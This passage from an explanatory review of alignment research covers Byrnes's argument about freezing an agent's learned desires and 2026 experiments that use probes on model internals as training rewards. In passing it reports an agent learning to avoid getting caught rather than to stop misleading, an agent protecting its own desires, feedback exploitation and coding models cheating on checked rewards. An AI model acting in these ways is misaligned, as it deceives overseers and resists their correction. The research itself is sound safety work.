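If the updates stop, the agent keeps the desires it has at the time. These are hard to predict because they depend on the order of its experiences and perhaps on chance. Byrnes considers this a minor problem compared with what happens when the agent meets something new. Suppose the cleaning robot's value function learned on tiled floors that loose grains are bad, and the owner then froze the value function. In a nursery with an indoor sandpit, the robot would empty the sandpit. If the updates had continued, a few complaints would have taught it to leave the sand there.

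The same could happen with a goal like "human flourishing". People find it easy to apply this phrase to strange new cases, and Byrnes thinks they do so by asking whether the case seems good to them, which draws on their innate reactions. An agent with a frozen desire has only the associations it has learned. If it considered talking an unhappy fundamentalist out of their religion, some of those associations would count for the plan and others against it, and the agent would have nothing else to decide between them.

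Engineers often stop training early to prevent a model from fitting errors in its data. This helps if the model learns the intended pattern first and the errors later. Byrnes doubts that desires form in this order. People get annoyed when they catch someone misleading them, so an agent would probably learn "don't get caught" before "don't mislead", and stopping early would preserve the wrong rule.

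Byrnes therefore considers more selective pauses. Designers might find a suitable concept inside the agent, make it strongly desirable by hand, and prevent other desires from outgrowing it. The agent might also protect its own desires, which is useful only if those desires are good. Third, the reward might include a predictor whose updates are paused, as in the spider rule. Byrnes does not claim that any of these resolves the dilemma.

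One commenter warned against assuming a safe midpoint exists, because an agent can have both problems at once. The robot could learn to exploit its owner's feedback and still misjudge the sandpit. Another commenter thought Byrnes gave too much weight to social instincts. This commenter argued that language models already reason sensibly about unfamiliar moral cases using what they have absorbed from human culture, and that people with ordinary social instincts lived alongside slavery for most of history. Byrnes agreed that present models are basically fine, but credited this to their imitation of human text and expected reinforcement learning to have a growing influence.

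### Experiments with internal signals as rewards

Training a model on a signal from its own internals can make that signal less accurate, so many safety researchers oppose the practice. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that the practice might still be very helpful for safety and that only research can settle this. A comment on the essay objects to selling such methods to leading AI companies, because developers need tools for reading models as an independent test of whether training has worked.

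Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) shares the concern about language models but considers the brain a partial exception. Prediction errors train the brain's beliefs and rewards train its desires, so a reward that depends on beliefs doesn't directly retrain them. Byrnes later added that this separation gives only partial protection. A commenter suggested limiting reward updates to the parts of a language model that hold its desires, though it is unclear whether a model has such parts.

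The most detailed experiment comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims. They used probes, which are small networks that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) and estimate whether some property is present. The training had four steps:

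1. The model answered questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history. One probe located factual claims in the answers, and another estimated which of them were false.
2. For each suspect claim, the model chose to maintain, retract or correct it, and wrote a response.
3. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections. They had learned to imitate the verdicts of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.
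4. The reward was the probe's score multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance.

The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model, without losing performance on standard benchmarks. Rewards from the probes cost about a ninetieth as much as verdicts from the larger model. Of every 100 false claims the original model would have made, the new system avoided 10 because training had made the model more accurate and 35 because inserting corrections into an answer improved the rest of it. Corrections and retractions resolved another 13.

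These figures also depend on the system writing 32 versions of each correction and keeping the one the probes scored highest. The original model, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no new training, had a reduction of about 31%. A large part of the improvement therefore came from the monitoring rather than the reward.

Prasad and colleagues' probes were well calibrated and took little compute. During training, they read the original model's activations as it processed the new model's text. The original model stayed fixed, so the same text always got the same probe score, whether or not the new model believed it. By Byrnes's definition, this is still a behaviourist reward, because it depended on the new model's text and not on its thoughts.

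Two other experiments scored written reasoning, which is closer to what Byrnes has in mind, although a model also controls what it writes in its reasoning. *EDIT* (2026) trains a model to mark exam answers step by step. After each step, a frozen copy of the model reads the reasoning so far and gives a probability for each possible mark. The reward includes a penalty if these probabilities move away from the correct mark. Suppose the correct mark is 3, and the copy's average estimate drops from 2.8 to 1.5 after the third step. That step then receives the penalty, even if the model gives the right mark at the end.

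Like Byrnes's paused predictor, a frozen copy provides a fixed standard, but it may stop describing the model as the model changes. *EDIT* checked this on 200 biology test runs and found that the trained model's own estimates remained very close to the copy's, with an average divergence of 0.026 on a scale where 0 means identical. The trained model's estimates were about twice as close to the copy's as those of a model trained with GRPO, a standard method that compares several attempts at the same task.

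*Drop the Act* (2026) uses a probe to detect performative reasoning, which a model writes for show. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The method discards every attempt whose average probe score $\bar p$ reaches a threshold. The threshold is 0.2 for one set of coding problems and 0.5 elsewhere. The table shows four invented attempts with a threshold of 0.5.

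| Answer | Probe score | Reward after the filter | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.2 | 1 | +1 |
| Right | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 0 | −1 |
| Right | 0.4 | 1 | +1 |

The last column is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, except that a discarded attempt gets 0. The second attempt was correct but performative, so training neither strengthens nor weakens it. The method never directly punishes a model for a bad probe score.

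An accurate probe may still be a poor reward. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trained models to invent useful practice tasks for other models, and used a probe on a frozen model to estimate how useful each valid task would be. The probe's accuracy and calibration weren't enough to predict whether training would succeed, so the researchers also measured how much the rewards varied before training. A probe that gave every task 0.9 when 90% of them were useful would be perfectly calibrated, but would give the task-writing model nothing to learn from.

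Whether a probe stays reliable also depends on how training uses it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable afterwards if training uses only its score and passes no gradient through it, so the training program never calculates which changes in the activations would improve the score. It also cites work on coding models trained with automatically checked rewards. Probes refitted for the task could still separate programs that cheated from honest ones, but general probes for deception did much worse, and a designer would need a general probe to reward honesty in unfamiliar situations.
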